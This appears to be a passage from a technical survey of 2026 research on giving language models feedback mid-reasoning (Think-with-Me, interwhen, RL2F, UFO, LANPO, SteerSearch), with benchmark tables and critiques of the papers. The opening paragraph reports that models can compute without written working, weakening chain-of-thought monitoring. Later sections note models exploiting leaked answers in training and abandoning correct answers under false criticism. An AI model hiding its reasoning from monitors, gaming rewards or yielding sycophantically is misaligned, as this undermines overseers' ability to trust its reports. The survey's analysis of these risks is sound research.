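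Finally, the model has to depend on the steps it writes down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. One of its tests measures how hard a problem a model can solve without written working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. A model like that can multiply 17 by 6 without writing anything down. If it does, a user who changes 112 to 102 in the trace corrects the written record, but not necessarily the calculation behind the answer.

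## Pausing the model at moments of doubt to ask for feedback

A user who edits or interrupts a trace has to decide when to step in. *Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Think-with-Me, a method that instead stops the model when it writes a word such as "wait" or "but", and asks a person or another model to judge the reasoning so far. SPLICE blocked these words after a hint because they often led the model back to its own argument.

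*Intervene When It Doubts*, from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, presents a method called Conjunction-Guided Intervention. The two papers very probably describe the same work under different names, since they share the same pause points, criteria, sources of feedback and training, and parts of their abstracts match almost word for word.

The choice of words came from a study of traces on MATH-500 problems, where "wait" and similar words usually began a round of checking or a new approach. Using these words more often was associated with higher accuracy before the model had found the right answer, but with lower accuracy afterwards, when further checking could replace the right answer with a wrong one. A good judge would therefore tell the model to continue until it has found the right answer and then to stop.

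### One pause, step by step

1. The model reasons until it writes one of the pause words.
2. The software sends the question and the unfinished trace to the judge. In most runs this is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has no answer key.
3. The judge assesses rationality (whether the logic, the facts and the approach are sound) and completeness (whether the trace has reached an answer in the required format).
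4. The software inserts the verdict into the trace between a pair of special tags, and the model continues.
5. If the model is still reasoning after ten verdicts, the software closes the trace and the model has to answer.

| | No final answer yet | Final answer reached |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound reasoning** | Continue | Stop and answer |
| **Faulty reasoning** | Change course, with a suggestion | Revise, with a suggestion |

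In one example problem, a class of between 30 and 50 archery students can't be split into several equal groups, with or without its two teachers. The number of students and the number two higher must both be prime, which leaves only 41. The model worked out that the number of students was prime and then wrote "But". The judge replied that the reasoning was sound but incomplete, and the model went on to answer 41. The untrained model, without feedback, also considered primes but questioned the idea at great length and answered 35. The judge's reply contained no mathematics, so it may have helped only by stopping the model from raising an objection.

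Some verdicts reveal much more of the answer. In one example, the model was asked for 1 raised to an enormous power and had so far only remarked on the size of the exponent. The judge called this incorrect reasoning and suggested using the fact that 1 to any power is 1, which is the answer.

### Training the model to use the verdicts

Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO on problems from the MATH training set. For each problem, the model made eight attempts, all with pauses and verdicts. Each attempt earned one point for a correct answer, one for a trace with feedback in the proper tags, and a length reward:

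$$r_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \min(0, s) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases} \qquad s = 0.5 - \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the attempt, and $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. With the format point included, a right answer earns 2.5 if it is the shortest attempt and 1.5 if it is the longest. A wrong answer earns at most 1.

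This reward does not measure whether the model followed the verdict, so following one increases the reward only if it leads to a right answer or a shorter trace. Since the judge has no answer key, some of the verdicts in training were probably wrong, and the model had an incentive to disregard those. This is a better basis for robustness than training only on correct feedback.

### The result on AIME 2024

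With a context window of 8,000 tokens, the trained model scored 73.85% on AIME 2024, while QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model working alone, scored 66.66%. In the abstract of *Beyond Model Scaling*, the trained model's traces are 81% shorter than QwQ-32B's, but the main results give averages of 1,182.5 tokens for the trained model and 4,052.8 for QwQ-32B, a reduction of 71%. Three other tables list 1,998.2 tokens for what seems to be the same run of the trained model, which would make the reduction 51%.

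The 8,000-token window hurts a model that writes long traces. With 32,000 tokens, Think-with-Me's lead over QwQ-32B shrank to 2.6 points (75.94% against 73.33%), but its traces were still 80% shorter. Accuracy also varied between runs. When Wang and colleagues repeated the 8,000-token test with 3 attempts per problem instead of 32, Think-with-Me scored 65.56%.

The method also ran a 72B judge alongside the 7B model, which raised graphics memory use from 41 GB to 188 GB. An AIME problem took 62 seconds with feedback and 50 without, even though feedback shortened the trace. But the method roughly halved the time on science and coding questions.

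### Stopping early or correcting errors

A verdict can help by ending the reasoning at the right time or by sending it in a better direction. Several variants of the experiment on AIME 2024, all using the 7B model, help separate these two effects.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Tokens in trace |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, no extra training | 40.00% | 3,375 |
| No feedback, told to think briefly | 52.74% | 2,573 |
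| No feedback, trained with the length reward only | 45.71% | 2,322 |
| Full feedback, no extra training | 33.75% | 2,151 |
| Verdict of "complete" or "incomplete" only | 44.06% | 2,178 |
| Full feedback, trained by SFT | 63.33% | 3,618 |
| Full feedback, trained by GRPO | 73.85% | 1,183 or 1,998 |

When the judge could only answer "complete" or "incomplete", so that the model could only be told to stop or go on, accuracy rose just 4 points above that of the model alone. Instructing the model to think briefly, without any judge, raised accuracy by almost 13 points. Shorter reasoning therefore seems to explain between 4 and 13 of the 34 points gained, and most of the rest seems to depend on verdicts about the quality of the reasoning. However, part of the gap between the 4-point and 34-point gains could be an artefact if the model in the two-verdict test had been trained with four verdicts.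 The judge probably didn't supply many answers, since it solved only 16.67% of these problems by itself.

Without training, feedback in the middle of the trace had mixed effects. It lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 and on MATH-500, where accuracy fell from 84.05% to 75.23%. But it raised accuracy on GPQA from 22.25% to 37.24% and on LiveCodeBench from 22.29% to 28.00%, perhaps partly because the traces became much shorter and fit more easily in the context window. When the same 72B model commented on finished answers, accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 87.00%. On those problems, the reasoning model could use comments in the familiar place, after its answer, but needed training to use them inside its trace.

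Wang and colleagues did not run the fully trained model without a judge, or with random verdicts, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from becoming receptive to feedback and how much from becoming better at mathematics. The best score also depended on an oddly precise balance of rewards. The model reached 73.85% with equal weights, but halving any one weight lowered its score to between 42% and 46%. This drop is hardest to explain for the format reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so a reward that every attempt earns has no effect on training, whatever its weight. Repeated training runs would show whether the high score was partly luck.

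Pausing at doubt words worked better than pausing at paragraph breaks (56.35%), after every sentence (51.11%) or every 256 tokens (38.33%). Wang and colleagues attribute this to the judge seeing a finished stretch of reasoning, though training the model with pauses at doubt words could also explain it. *UPAIR* (2026) instead tracks the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities and assesses progress when uncertainty stays high or low. *Less is More* (2026) uses uncertainty without a judge. It adjusts token selection at the few points where the model is unsure, which improved a 7B DeepSeek-R1 model by 9.28% on average over six benchmarks.

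### Five students as judges

Five computer science graduate students replaced the judge in a smaller test with 90 runs per benchmark. At each pause, they read the trace and pressed a button to choose a verdict.

| Benchmark | No feedback | Students | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.44% | 61.62% | 65.56% |
| AIME 2025 | 38.89% | 61.11% | 55.56% |
| MATH-500 | 86.67% | 90.00% | 92.23% |
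| GPQA | 25.56% | 64.44% | 66.67% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.67% | 34.44% | 36.67% |

The students did about as well as the model judge, with a difference of two to four runs out of 90 on most benchmarks. Their feedback was much shorter, averaging 47 tokens per AIME 2024 problem against the model's 389. They spent about 27 seconds on each of these problems over four pauses, or about seven seconds per pause. That is too little time to check a step of competition mathematics carefully, so much of the benefit may come from quick judgements about whether the reasoning has an answer and looks sensible.

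### Outside mathematics

Wang and colleagues trained only on mathematics but also tested on science questions, programming, instruction-following and story writing. The size of the gain on GPQA is uncertain because two tables give different figures. Accuracy rises from 22.25% to 65.22% in one and from 15.23% to 29.90% in the other, though the average trace length for Think-with-Me is the same in both.

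On LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose from 22.29% to 34.86%, but the model trained with only the length reward reached 37.71% without any feedback. The judge may therefore have contributed nothing to the programming gain. In the story test, people gave the feedback, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared 20 samples with the base model's, too few to conclude much.

All these tests used the same kinds of pauses and verdicts as the model's training, so they are evidence of transfer to other subjects but not to other kinds of feedback, such as an ordinary message from a user.

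### Programs that check a running trace

The judge in Think-with-Me has to form an opinion. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, use programs that test parts of the trace against fixed rules, and they don't train the model. On a maze problem, the method works as follows:

1. After every 40 paragraph breaks, the software makes a copy of the run, while the original keeps reasoning.
2. A prompt asks the copy to list the moves made so far.
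3. A program tests whether the moves are legal. If they are, the original carries on undisturbed.
4. If a move is illegal, the software deletes what the original has written since the copy and inserts a message about the violation. The message may begin with "Wait" or appear as the output of a tool.
5. If the model still breaks a rule after five such corrections, the system returns "No solution".

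An earlier version of *interwhen*, presented at ICLR 2026, made the model write its trace in a special format that software could read. The copy makes the special format unnecessary.

The method suits tasks whose rules can be written as code and checked partway through, such as mazes, logic puzzles, programming and the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. In the baker's problem, a program could reject 17 × 6 = 112, but it couldn't easily tell whether multiplying was the right step. The method also covers agents that follow a written policy. If a shop's policy requires refunds to go to the original payment source, a program can check that the refund account matches it before a cancellation goes through. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote such programs from the policy documents.

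| Task, with Qwen3-30B | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom customer service | 32.2% | 87.7% |
| Largest logic puzzles | 79.2% | 90.6% |
| Relative positions on a map | 74.7% | 84.7% |
| Game of 24 | 95.0% | 97.2% |

Rules from the telecom policy alone raised the score only to 42.1%. It reached 71.1% after the researchers added rules based on failures in a few traces, and 87.7% when they also checked that the agent had made all the tool calls the request needed. Some of the gain therefore comes from adapting the checks to the benchmark. Stronger models gained less on a harder set of agent tasks, where GPT-5.4 went from 55.0% to 57.7%.

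Bhat and colleagues also measured how much the messages changed the model's answer. They replayed saved maze traces with and without each message, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the probability of the correct option. The first message raised that probability from 0.40 to 0.88 on average. The model was very receptive for one without special training, perhaps because the messages identified a definite violation.

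Checking during the reasoning also did better than checking only the finished answer. With the same checks and up to four attempts at each programming problem, checking during the reasoning scored 76.5%, compared with 64.0% for checking only the finished answer.

### When the verdict or the checker is wrong

Suppose the model in the baker's problem has written "112 − 45 = 67. But" and the judge misses the multiplication error. The judge then returns "sound and complete", and the model has to stop just where it might have started to check. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that wrong verdicts can mislead the model and that their method has no way to correct them. They suggest that the reward for right answers teaches the model to give harmful feedback less weight, but they did not test this by inserting wrong verdicts. The indirect evidence is that accuracy depends on the judge's quality. On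 AIME 2024, it fell to 63.33% with a 32B judge and rose to 76.56% with the stronger Kimi K2.

Bhat and colleagues analyse wrong feedback mathematically. At each step, a trace that complies with the rules goes wrong with probability $\delta$, and one that has gone wrong recovers by itself with probability $\gamma$. The checker catches a share $\beta$ of violations and correctly passes a share $\beta'$ of compliant states. The chances of staying compliant ($a$) and of recovering ($b$) then become

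$$a = \beta'(1-\delta) + (1-\beta')\,\phi_{\text{safe}}, \qquad b = \beta\,\phi_{\text{fix}} + (1-\beta)\,\gamma$$

where $\phi_{\text{fix}}$ is the chance that feedback repairs a faulty trace, and $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ the chance that a good trace survives a false alarm. The first corresponds to receptiveness and the second to robustness to misleading feedback. In the long run, the trace complies with probability $b/(1-a+b)$.

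The same checker can help one model and harm another. For example, with $\phi_{\text{fix}} = 0.6$ and $\phi_{\text{safe}} = 0.5$, a checker that catches 90% of violations but raises a false alarm on 20% of compliant states improves a weak model with $\delta = \gamma = 0.1$ from 50% compliance to 75%. It lowers a stronger model with $\delta = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.3$ from 94% to 83%, because that model has few errors to fix and many good steps that false alarms can spoil.

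Bhat and colleagues estimated most of these quantities for two telecom rules. The checker raised no false alarms for either rule, so they could not estimate $\phi_{\text{safe}}$. For less reliable checkers, they propose milder wording, such as "consider this suggestion if appropriate", but do not report testing it.

False alarms occurred with vague rules. One safety benchmark includes warnings against calling tools before agents have the necessary information. Programs based on such warnings raised the safety score from 48.75% to 58.34%, but they also blocked legitimate calls and made agents less helpful on tasks they could have done safely. Mistakes in reading the trace were rare, with 5 wrong states out of about 12,000 from mazes. When the copy returned no state, the checker did not intervene and the model continued as usual.

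If a checker keeps rejecting a correct answer, the model cannot override it. The model can only change its answer or, after five corrections, end with "No solution".

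## Training on dialogues with a teacher who knows the answer

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, by Klissarov, Cook and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents a method called Reinforcement Learning with Language Feedback, or RL2F. It trains a student model through conversations with a teacher that, unlike the judge in Think-with-Me, has the solution. RL2F turns ordinary problems with checkable answers into dialogues, so nobody has to collect real conversations.

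### From a problem to a dialogue

The dialogue follows the same loop as *Feedback Friction*, with the teacher commenting on each wrong answer without revealing the solution. A program checks the answers, and the student earns a reward of 1 if it gets one right before the turns run out, and nothing otherwise. In symbols:

$$y_t \sim S(\cdot \mid x, y_1, f_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, f_{t-1}), \qquad f_t \sim T(\cdot \mid x, y_1, f_1, \dots, y_t, k)$$

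$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_t \text{ is right for some } t \le N \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $S$ is the student, $T$ the teacher, $x$ the problem, $y_t$ the student's answer on turn $t$, $f_t$ the teacher's comment on that answer, and $N$ the maximum number of turns. Only the teacher receives $k$, which may be a reference solution or the results of hidden tests.

The teacher can be a copy of the student, because $k$ alone gives it an advantage. A model that would itself have written 17 × 6 = 112 can still find that error if it is given the worked solution.

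In one dialogue with Gemini 2.5 Flash, recorded after training, the task is to find how the solution to an equation for a travelling wave behaves as $x - t$ becomes very large. The student first answers $-1/(x-t)$, which tends to zero. The teacher replies that the student was wrong to assume that the solution tends to zero. The student then proposes a constant, $(\sqrt{5}-1)/2$. The teacher objects that not every solution has the form $a + b/(x-t)$. On its third attempt, the student looks for solutions close to 1 and finds the correct answer, $1 + 1/\sqrt{x-t}$.

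In training, this dialogue would receive a reward of 1, the same as a right first answer. In a companion paper by an overlapping team, *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) discount the reward by a factor of 0.7 for each turn, so the student gets a larger reward by finishing early. Neither version directly rewards the student for following advice, which raises the reward only because it tends to lead to the right answer.

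### The models before training

Klissarov and colleagues first tested GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models without extra training. They used HardMath2 (graduate-level applied mathematics), ARC-AGI (puzzles about patterns in grids), Codeforces (competitive programming) and tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard. All four models solved more problems as the turns went on, but they left many unsolved even though the teacher had privileged information. The larger Gemini models did better than the smaller ones, and GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro throughout. On HardMath2, the first attempts of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost equally accurate, so the difference there came from how they revised.

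These results would mean little if the teacher gave the answers away, so the researchers searched each comment for the answer and had a language model judge whether the comment revealed the solution. The two checks flagged 0.3% of cases on average. But both look for a complete solution, so a comment can pass while revealing part of one. In the wave dialogue, for example, the student's trace mentions a hint to reconsider solutions that tend to 1, and 1 is the first term of the answer.

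### What the training added

The first training experiment used olympiad problems from the Omni-MATH collection and Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model. SFT on worked solutions and single-turn RL improved first attempts about as much as RL2F did, but the lead grew from turn to turn only with RL2F.

Cook and colleagues ran a very similar experiment on the same model. They trained it three times, with different random seeds, on dialogues of at most four turns, and it kept improving for up to ten turns in testing. Single-turn RL with four times as many attempts per problem matched it on the first turn but then fell behind, so the extra attempts don't explain the difference. Imitating successful dialogues helped less than RL. A stronger teacher made a clear difference during testing but little during training, which is convenient for developers who have no stronger model to use as the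 teacher.

Klissarov and colleagues trained a reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a private set of mathematics problems harder than Omni-MATH. With a teacher's comments, the trained Flash was nearly as accurate on HardMath2 as the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Single-turn RL improved Flash only slightly.

### Transfer to other tasks

The same version of Flash, trained only on mathematics, then took three other tests with a teacher. One was Linguini, a set of language puzzles from BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

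| Task, with a teacher | Before training | Single-turn RL | RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 20.47 | 20.47 | 23.56 |
| Codeforces | 33.33 | 32.77 | 37.03 |
| Linguini | 42.00 | 42.35 | 56.00 |

The average gain is about 7 points, and two-thirds of it comes from Linguini. The other two tasks gain between 3 and 4 points each, and the table has no error margins, so these gains could be partly noise. Single-turn RL on mathematics did not transfer to any of these tasks.

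Ten more tests had no teacher. In these, the model took several steps in a game or another interactive task and responded to the results.

| Task, without a teacher | Before training | Single-turn RL | RL2F | Change with RL2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Connect Wall | 53.00 | 44.75 | 72.00 | +19.00 |
| Maze Navigation | 75.00 | 78.35 | 87.50 | +12.50 |
| Circuit Decoding | 17.92 | 31.85 | 26.42 | +8.50 |
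| Twenty Questions | 91.75 | 91.60 | 95.50 | +3.75 |
| Eliciting User Preferences | 29.32 | 27.40 | 32.50 | +3.18 |
| Wordle | 56.72 | 57.42 | 59.03 | +2.31 |
| Poker | 36.82 | 36.95 | 38.71 | +1.89 |
| Movie Recommendations | 69.34 | 68.22 | 69.61 | +0.27 |
| Word Chaining | 36.50 | 34.68 | 35.50 | −1.00 |
| Aider code editing | 21.33 | 12.15 | 18.67 | −2.66 |

The paper reports average scores of 46.92 before training and 51.65 after RL2F, but the rows average 48.77 and 53.54. The gain is just under 5 points by both calculations. The first three tasks account for more than four-fifths of it, and the other seven improved by about 1 point on average. Single-turn RL outperformed RL2F on Circuit Decoding, so the gain on that task may come from mathematical training in general. These tests provide little evidence about receptiveness to a person, because feedback such as a maze reporting a wall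 is always correct, while a person's feedback can be wrong.

Cook and colleagues' transfer results are closer to ordinary use. Training on mathematics helped Gemma use feedback on programming problems, and vice versa. The researchers also tested problems that a simulated user reveals piece by piece. On mathematics problems of this kind, training on dialogues with a teacher raised accuracy from 62.7% to 69.9%, compared with 63.7% after single-turn RL. When the whole problem came at once, accuracy was about 94% after either kind of training.

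A trained model still tended to answer too early when facts were missing. To counter this, the researchers added a round of SFT on dialogues in which they had replaced some of the student's wrong answers with useful questions. After both this round and RL, the model was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification.

### Retries and feedback

A student with ten turns may reach the right answer by guessing repeatedly, without using the teacher's feedback. Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* They paired thirteen open models as students and teachers, without further training, and compared the results with runs in which the student retried without comments. The table shows the percentage points gained over ten attempts.

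| Task | Retries only | Comments from the best teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini | 7.6 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI | 11.6 | 23.1 |

Retries alone produced roughly half the gain, even though the right-hand column uses the teacher that worked best for each student. The choice of student also affected the gain much more than the choice of teacher, which supports training students to use feedback.

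Retries can't fully explain the RL2F results, because the trained and untrained models had the same number of turns. But the training may have made the student's later attempts more varied, which would help even if the student ignored the comments. A simple test would be to give the trained student "try again" instead of the teacher's comments, but Klissarov and colleagues don't report one.

Cook and colleagues offer some evidence that the comments themselves matter. After each comment, they measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer. This probability rose steadily over the conversation for a model trained on successful dialogues, but showed no clear trend for the original model. More varied guessing alone would be unlikely to produce the steady rise.

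### In-context plasticity

A neural network's plasticity is its ability to change its predictions in response to new information, usually by changing its weights. Klissarov and colleagues propose that models also differ in "in-context plasticity", the ability to change their predictions within a conversation while their weights stay fixed. They suggest that RL2F works by increasing this ability.

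The evidence is three pairs of dialogues on HardMath2 problems. In each pair, the trained Flash changes its answer and succeeds, while the original Flash mostly keeps its original answer. There is no count of how often each model behaves this way. The teacher was also responding to different attempts, so the two models received different comments, and those to the original model were often worse.

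In the wave problem, for example, the original model keeps answering $-1/(x-t)$. The teacher first questions this answer, but then suggests adding a small correction. The problem asks only for the leading behaviour, which the correction would not change, so repeating the answer is consistent with the teacher's latest advice. In the second pair, the teacher gives the original model a misleading hint about one end of the interval, but directs the trained model to the two places where the solution changes steeply.

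The third pair is the most revealing. The problem asks for an approximate solution that holds when a number $\varepsilon$ is very small. Both models give the same formula:

$$y = 1 + \frac{e}{2}\left(1 + \operatorname{erf}\frac{x}{\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}\right) + H(x)\left(e^{1-x} - e\right)$$

Here erf is a smooth step from −1 to 1, and $H(x)$ is 0 for negative $x$ and 1 for positive $x$. The teacher tells both models that this is wrong. The original model repeats it. The trained model replaces it with

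$$y = 1 + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \operatorname{erf}\frac{x}{\sqrt{2\varepsilon}}\right)e^{1-x}$$

and the paper presents this as a successful use of feedback. But the first formula was right too. It joins the approximations on either side of zero in a standard textbook way. For small $\varepsilon$, the two formulas differ by at most about half of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which disappears at the level of accuracy the problem asks for. The answer checker probably failed to recognise an equivalent answer, and the teacher then invented a fault. By the definitions used here, the original model was robust to misleading feedback, and the trained model accepted a false correction.

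In a more encouraging passage from the second pair, the teacher tells the trained model that its equation contains a term that should not be there. The model first says that the equation seems correct, then reworks the scaling and finds that the term is negligible. So it can check a comment before accepting it, at least when the comment is right.

### Predicting the teacher's comments

In an extension of RL2F, the student also learns to write the teacher's side of the dialogue. Training raises the probability

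$$S(f_t \mid x, y_1, f_1, \dots, y_t)$$

of each comment the teacher made. The privileged information $k$ is missing, so the student has to work out from the attempt alone what an informed teacher would criticise. At test time, the model plays both parts, criticising its own answer and then revising it.

This self-taught model did better than a model receiving comments from a teacher with the solution, which is surprising because the self-taught model had to criticize its own work without the solution. It may have done better because predicting expert comments also teaches the model the subject, so it makes fewer mistakes to begin with.

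Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) report supporting results in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. Because users usually want a good first answer without a conversation, they use comments in training but judge the model mainly on its unaided first attempt. Each training dialogue has two turns, with Llama-3.1 8B as the learner and the much larger Qwen3-235B, which has no reference answer, as the critic.

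One of their methods is comment prediction, much as in RL2F. In the other, self-distillation, the model trains to produce its corrected second answer directly from the question, as if it had never needed the comment. The strength of each update is

$$A = R(y_1) - \bar{R}_0$$

where $R(y_1)$ is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{R}_0$ is the average score of the first attempts. If a quarter of the first attempts succeed, a right second answer gets +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. GRPO would normally compare with the average second attempt instead. But if the comments are so good that every second attempt succeeds, that leaves nothing to learn from, even though the first attempts are still poor.

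Each cell below gives the accuracy of the first attempt and then the accuracy after one comment.

| Task | RL on two turns | Self-distillation | Comment prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 35.2 → 63.6 | 80.2 → 89.6 | 88.0 → 91.0 |
| Shortest Path (grids) | 38.4 → 83.6 | 83.0 → 89.2 | 90.5 → 97.6 |
| MATH-500 | 52.3 → 69.2 | 54.8 → 72.5 | 56.7 → 77.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 → 14.2 | 8.8 → 18.5 | 8.3 → 25.0 |

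Plain RL on two turns is closest to basic RL2F. On these four tests, its first attempts were no better than those of a model trained by single-turn RL. The two new methods greatly improved first attempts on the puzzles and helped a little in mathematics. Accuracy after a comment also rose on every task, so these methods did not make the model worse at using comments.

Some of the gain probably comes from copying a stronger model. In one example, the learner wrongly answers that a grid has no path to the destination. The critic lists every cell on the route, and the learner turns the list into moves. In another, the critic supplies the correct final sum, 56,841. When Song and colleagues replaced the comments with a single sentence indicating whether the answer was correct, self-distillation worked much less well. The drop reflects the loss of both the explanations and any answers the comments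 contained.

### Training with only "try again"

Liu and colleagues' method, Unary Feedback as Observation (UFO), uses feedback with almost no content. The software adds "Try again" after each wrong answer and ends the dialogue after a right one. This requires a dataset with an answer key but no teacher. A version of the paper appeared at NeurIPS as *Let's Try Again*.

The method addresses a specific failure. When a model trained by single-turn RL failed a problem five times in a row, it gave exactly the same answer all five times in about 70% of cases. UFO discourages this through its reward:

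$$R = \gamma^n - \lambda\left(1 - \frac{E}{n}\right)$$

The first term applies only if the model answers correctly, on turn $n$. $E$ is the number of different answers it gave, $\gamma$ is below 1 (0.5 in the main comparison), and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for repetition. If a model answers the baker's problem with 67, 67 and then 57, it earns $0.5^3 - \lambda/3$. If it answers 67 and then 57, it earns 0.25 with no penalty.

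The table gives the share of problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved within five turns after training on mathematics.

| Test | Before training | Single-turn RL | UFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-style problems (as in training) | 52.3 | 79.7 | 88.5 |
| TheoremQA (theorems) | 28.3 | 32.0 | 40.8 |
| HotpotQA (factual questions) | 7.8 | 19.5 | 26.6 |
| GPQA (science) | 51.6 | 50.1 | 52.3 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 75.2 | 66.8 | 85.2 |

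The largest gain over single-turn RL in the main experiments was 14%. Results on other models were mostly similar. One exception was the 7B Qwen model, which scored 56.9% on GPQA after UFO, more than after single-turn RL but less than the 62.5% it scored before either kind of training.

The model learned to try a different answer. It can't have learned to use an explanation, because "try again" means only that the last answer was wrong. On MMLU, which has four options per question, a model that never repeats an answer is certain to be right by its fourth attempt. This persistence is useful and may account for part of what RL2F achieves too, but it is a narrower skill than understanding that the multiplication was wrong and the subtraction was fine. All the models in these experiments were small, with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

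### Copying the feedback or ignoring it

*LANPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways that adding feedback to RL can also fail. The first is information leakage. When the correct answer to a problem was in the model's context during training, its training scores rose sharply, but its test scores were no better than with ordinary GRPO, because the model had learned to exploit the answer it was given. This is why RL2F depends on a teacher that doesn't reveal solutions.

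They call the second failure behaviour collapse. To avoid leakage, they showed the model correct solutions to other problems, and it learned to ignore them. In one case, the problem is about reflections in geometry and the solved example is about parallel lines. The model writes that the example doesn't apply because the problems differ, and starts from scratch, although the same method would have worked. Training gave it little incentive to use the example, because the reward is the same either way. Ignoring the teacher would hurt a student in RL2F more, because the teacher's comments concern the student's own mistake.

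LANPO is designed to avoid both failures. The model can review its own earlier attempt at a problem, but without being told whether that attempt was right. Material from other problems is limited to general lessons and included only when a relevance score is at least 0.9. An initial round of SFT trains the model to write and use such material. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for a 7B Qwen model.

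| Training | Alone | Reviewing its own answer | With retrieved lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 42.79 | 44.09 | 39.56 |
| LANPO, own attempts | 44.27 | 45.80 | – |
| LANPO, lessons from other problems | 44.68 | – | 47.38 |

Retrieved lessons harmed the GRPO model but helped the one trained to use them, which is good evidence that training can change how a model responds to outside text. But nearly all of the improvement from lessons was on one benchmark, AMC. A 14B model trained the same way did slightly worse with lessons (63.91) than without (64.91). In the paper's text, the score of 47.38 is attributed to using both kinds of feedback with self-correction, but in its table that score is listed for lessons alone, and the combined version scored 45.06.

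### Feedback that is almost never wrong

An RL2F student receives a comment only after the checker has marked its answer wrong, and the comment comes from a teacher that has the solution. Unless the checker or the teacher makes a mistake, the student has an error to fix every time it receives a comment in training. It therefore loses nothing by treating all criticism as justified, and it never practises keeping a right answer when someone objects, as it would need to if a user insisted that 17 × 6 is 112 rather than 102.

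Checker mistakes could make this worse. If the training problems included cases like the third HardMath2 dialogue, training would have rewarded the student for abandoning correct answers. Klissarov and colleagues don't report how often their checker rejected correct answers. They ask whether training for adaptability could encourage sycophancy, but leave the question open.

UFO shows the same gap more clearly, because "Try again" always means that the last answer was wrong. In most runs by Song and colleagues, a right answer also ended the dialogue, though their critic had no answer key and must sometimes have criticised the wrong step. LANPO is a partial exception, because the model reviews earlier attempts that may be right. This gives it some practice in leaving good work alone, but not in doing so when someone tells it the work is wrong.

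None of these papers tests its trained models on false criticism. The closest evidence comes from chemistry. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) followed a model through three stages of training and, at each stage, told it that its answers were wrong whether or not they were. This feedback lowered accuracy by 3.2 to 3.7 points at the first stage and by 8.7 to 9.2 points at the third. The model abandoned correct answers most readily after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. This training differs from RL2F, but the result shows that a model can become more likely to give up correct answers when criticised as its training proceeds. RL2F could guard against this by having the teacher sometimes challenge a correct answer and rewarding the student for keeping it, much as other researchers have trained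 models on both right and wrong persuasion.

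## Training search agents to follow a user who changes the question

In the RL2F and UFO dialogues, the question stays the same and the student only has to find a better answer. Thakur and colleagues train models for users who change the question before the model has answered it.

The models are search agents, which reason in a marked block, write a search query, read the passages that come back, and repeat this until they are ready to answer. In these experiments, the passages come from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The baseline training method, Search-R1, uses RL to reward a correct final answer to one fixed question per attempt. The new method, SteerSearch, adds a simulated user who interrupts.

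### Finding the new evidence and giving the old answer

One test begins by asking whose body the climber Conrad Anker found. While the agent is searching, the user asks which mountaineer took part in the first three British expeditions to a major Himalayan peak. The user then asks what those expeditions were and which mountain they attempted. The right final answer is Mount Everest. An agent trained with Search-R1 found a page on the Everest expeditions and noted that George Mallory had been on the first. It then wrote that it needed to say whose body Anker had found, and answered "George Mallory".

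Thakur and colleagues use the term "answer-target anchoring" for cases where the agent retrieves evidence for the latest question but answers an earlier one. The agent acts on the new message until the last step, unlike the models that showed self-doubt and disputed updates in mathematics.

The agent can't simply discard the first question, because a follow-up often depends on it. In another of the paper's examples, the agent has found that Louis Dunbar played for the Harlem Globetrotters, and the user asks how many countries that team has played in. The agent has to keep the team's name in order to answer, but stop searching for it.

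Some of the published failures are less clear. In one, the user's last question was which female rappers other than Nicki Minaj are on the remix of a Ludacris song. The Search-R1 agent named Diamond, Eve and Trina, matching the retrieved page, but the answer key has only Eve and Trina. The user had earlier asked about Diamond by her legal name, so the original question was probably who appears alongside her, and the last message left that detail out. The SteerSearch agent answered "Eve and Trina" and was marked correct, although its reasoning had just listed all three.

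### Training with interruptions

Both methods start with SFT on 4,000 example searches by GPT-5.4, half of which contain interruptions. RL then uses 40,000 questions. Search-R1 presents every question whole, while SteerSearch splits 24,000 of them into several messages and leaves 16,000 whole, so that the agent doesn't come to depend on being interrupted. An attempt with interruptions runs as follows:

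1. The agent receives the first message and starts to reason and search.
2. After a random number of turns, at most five, the software adds the next message as a new user turn. The earlier searches and retrieved passages stay in the context.
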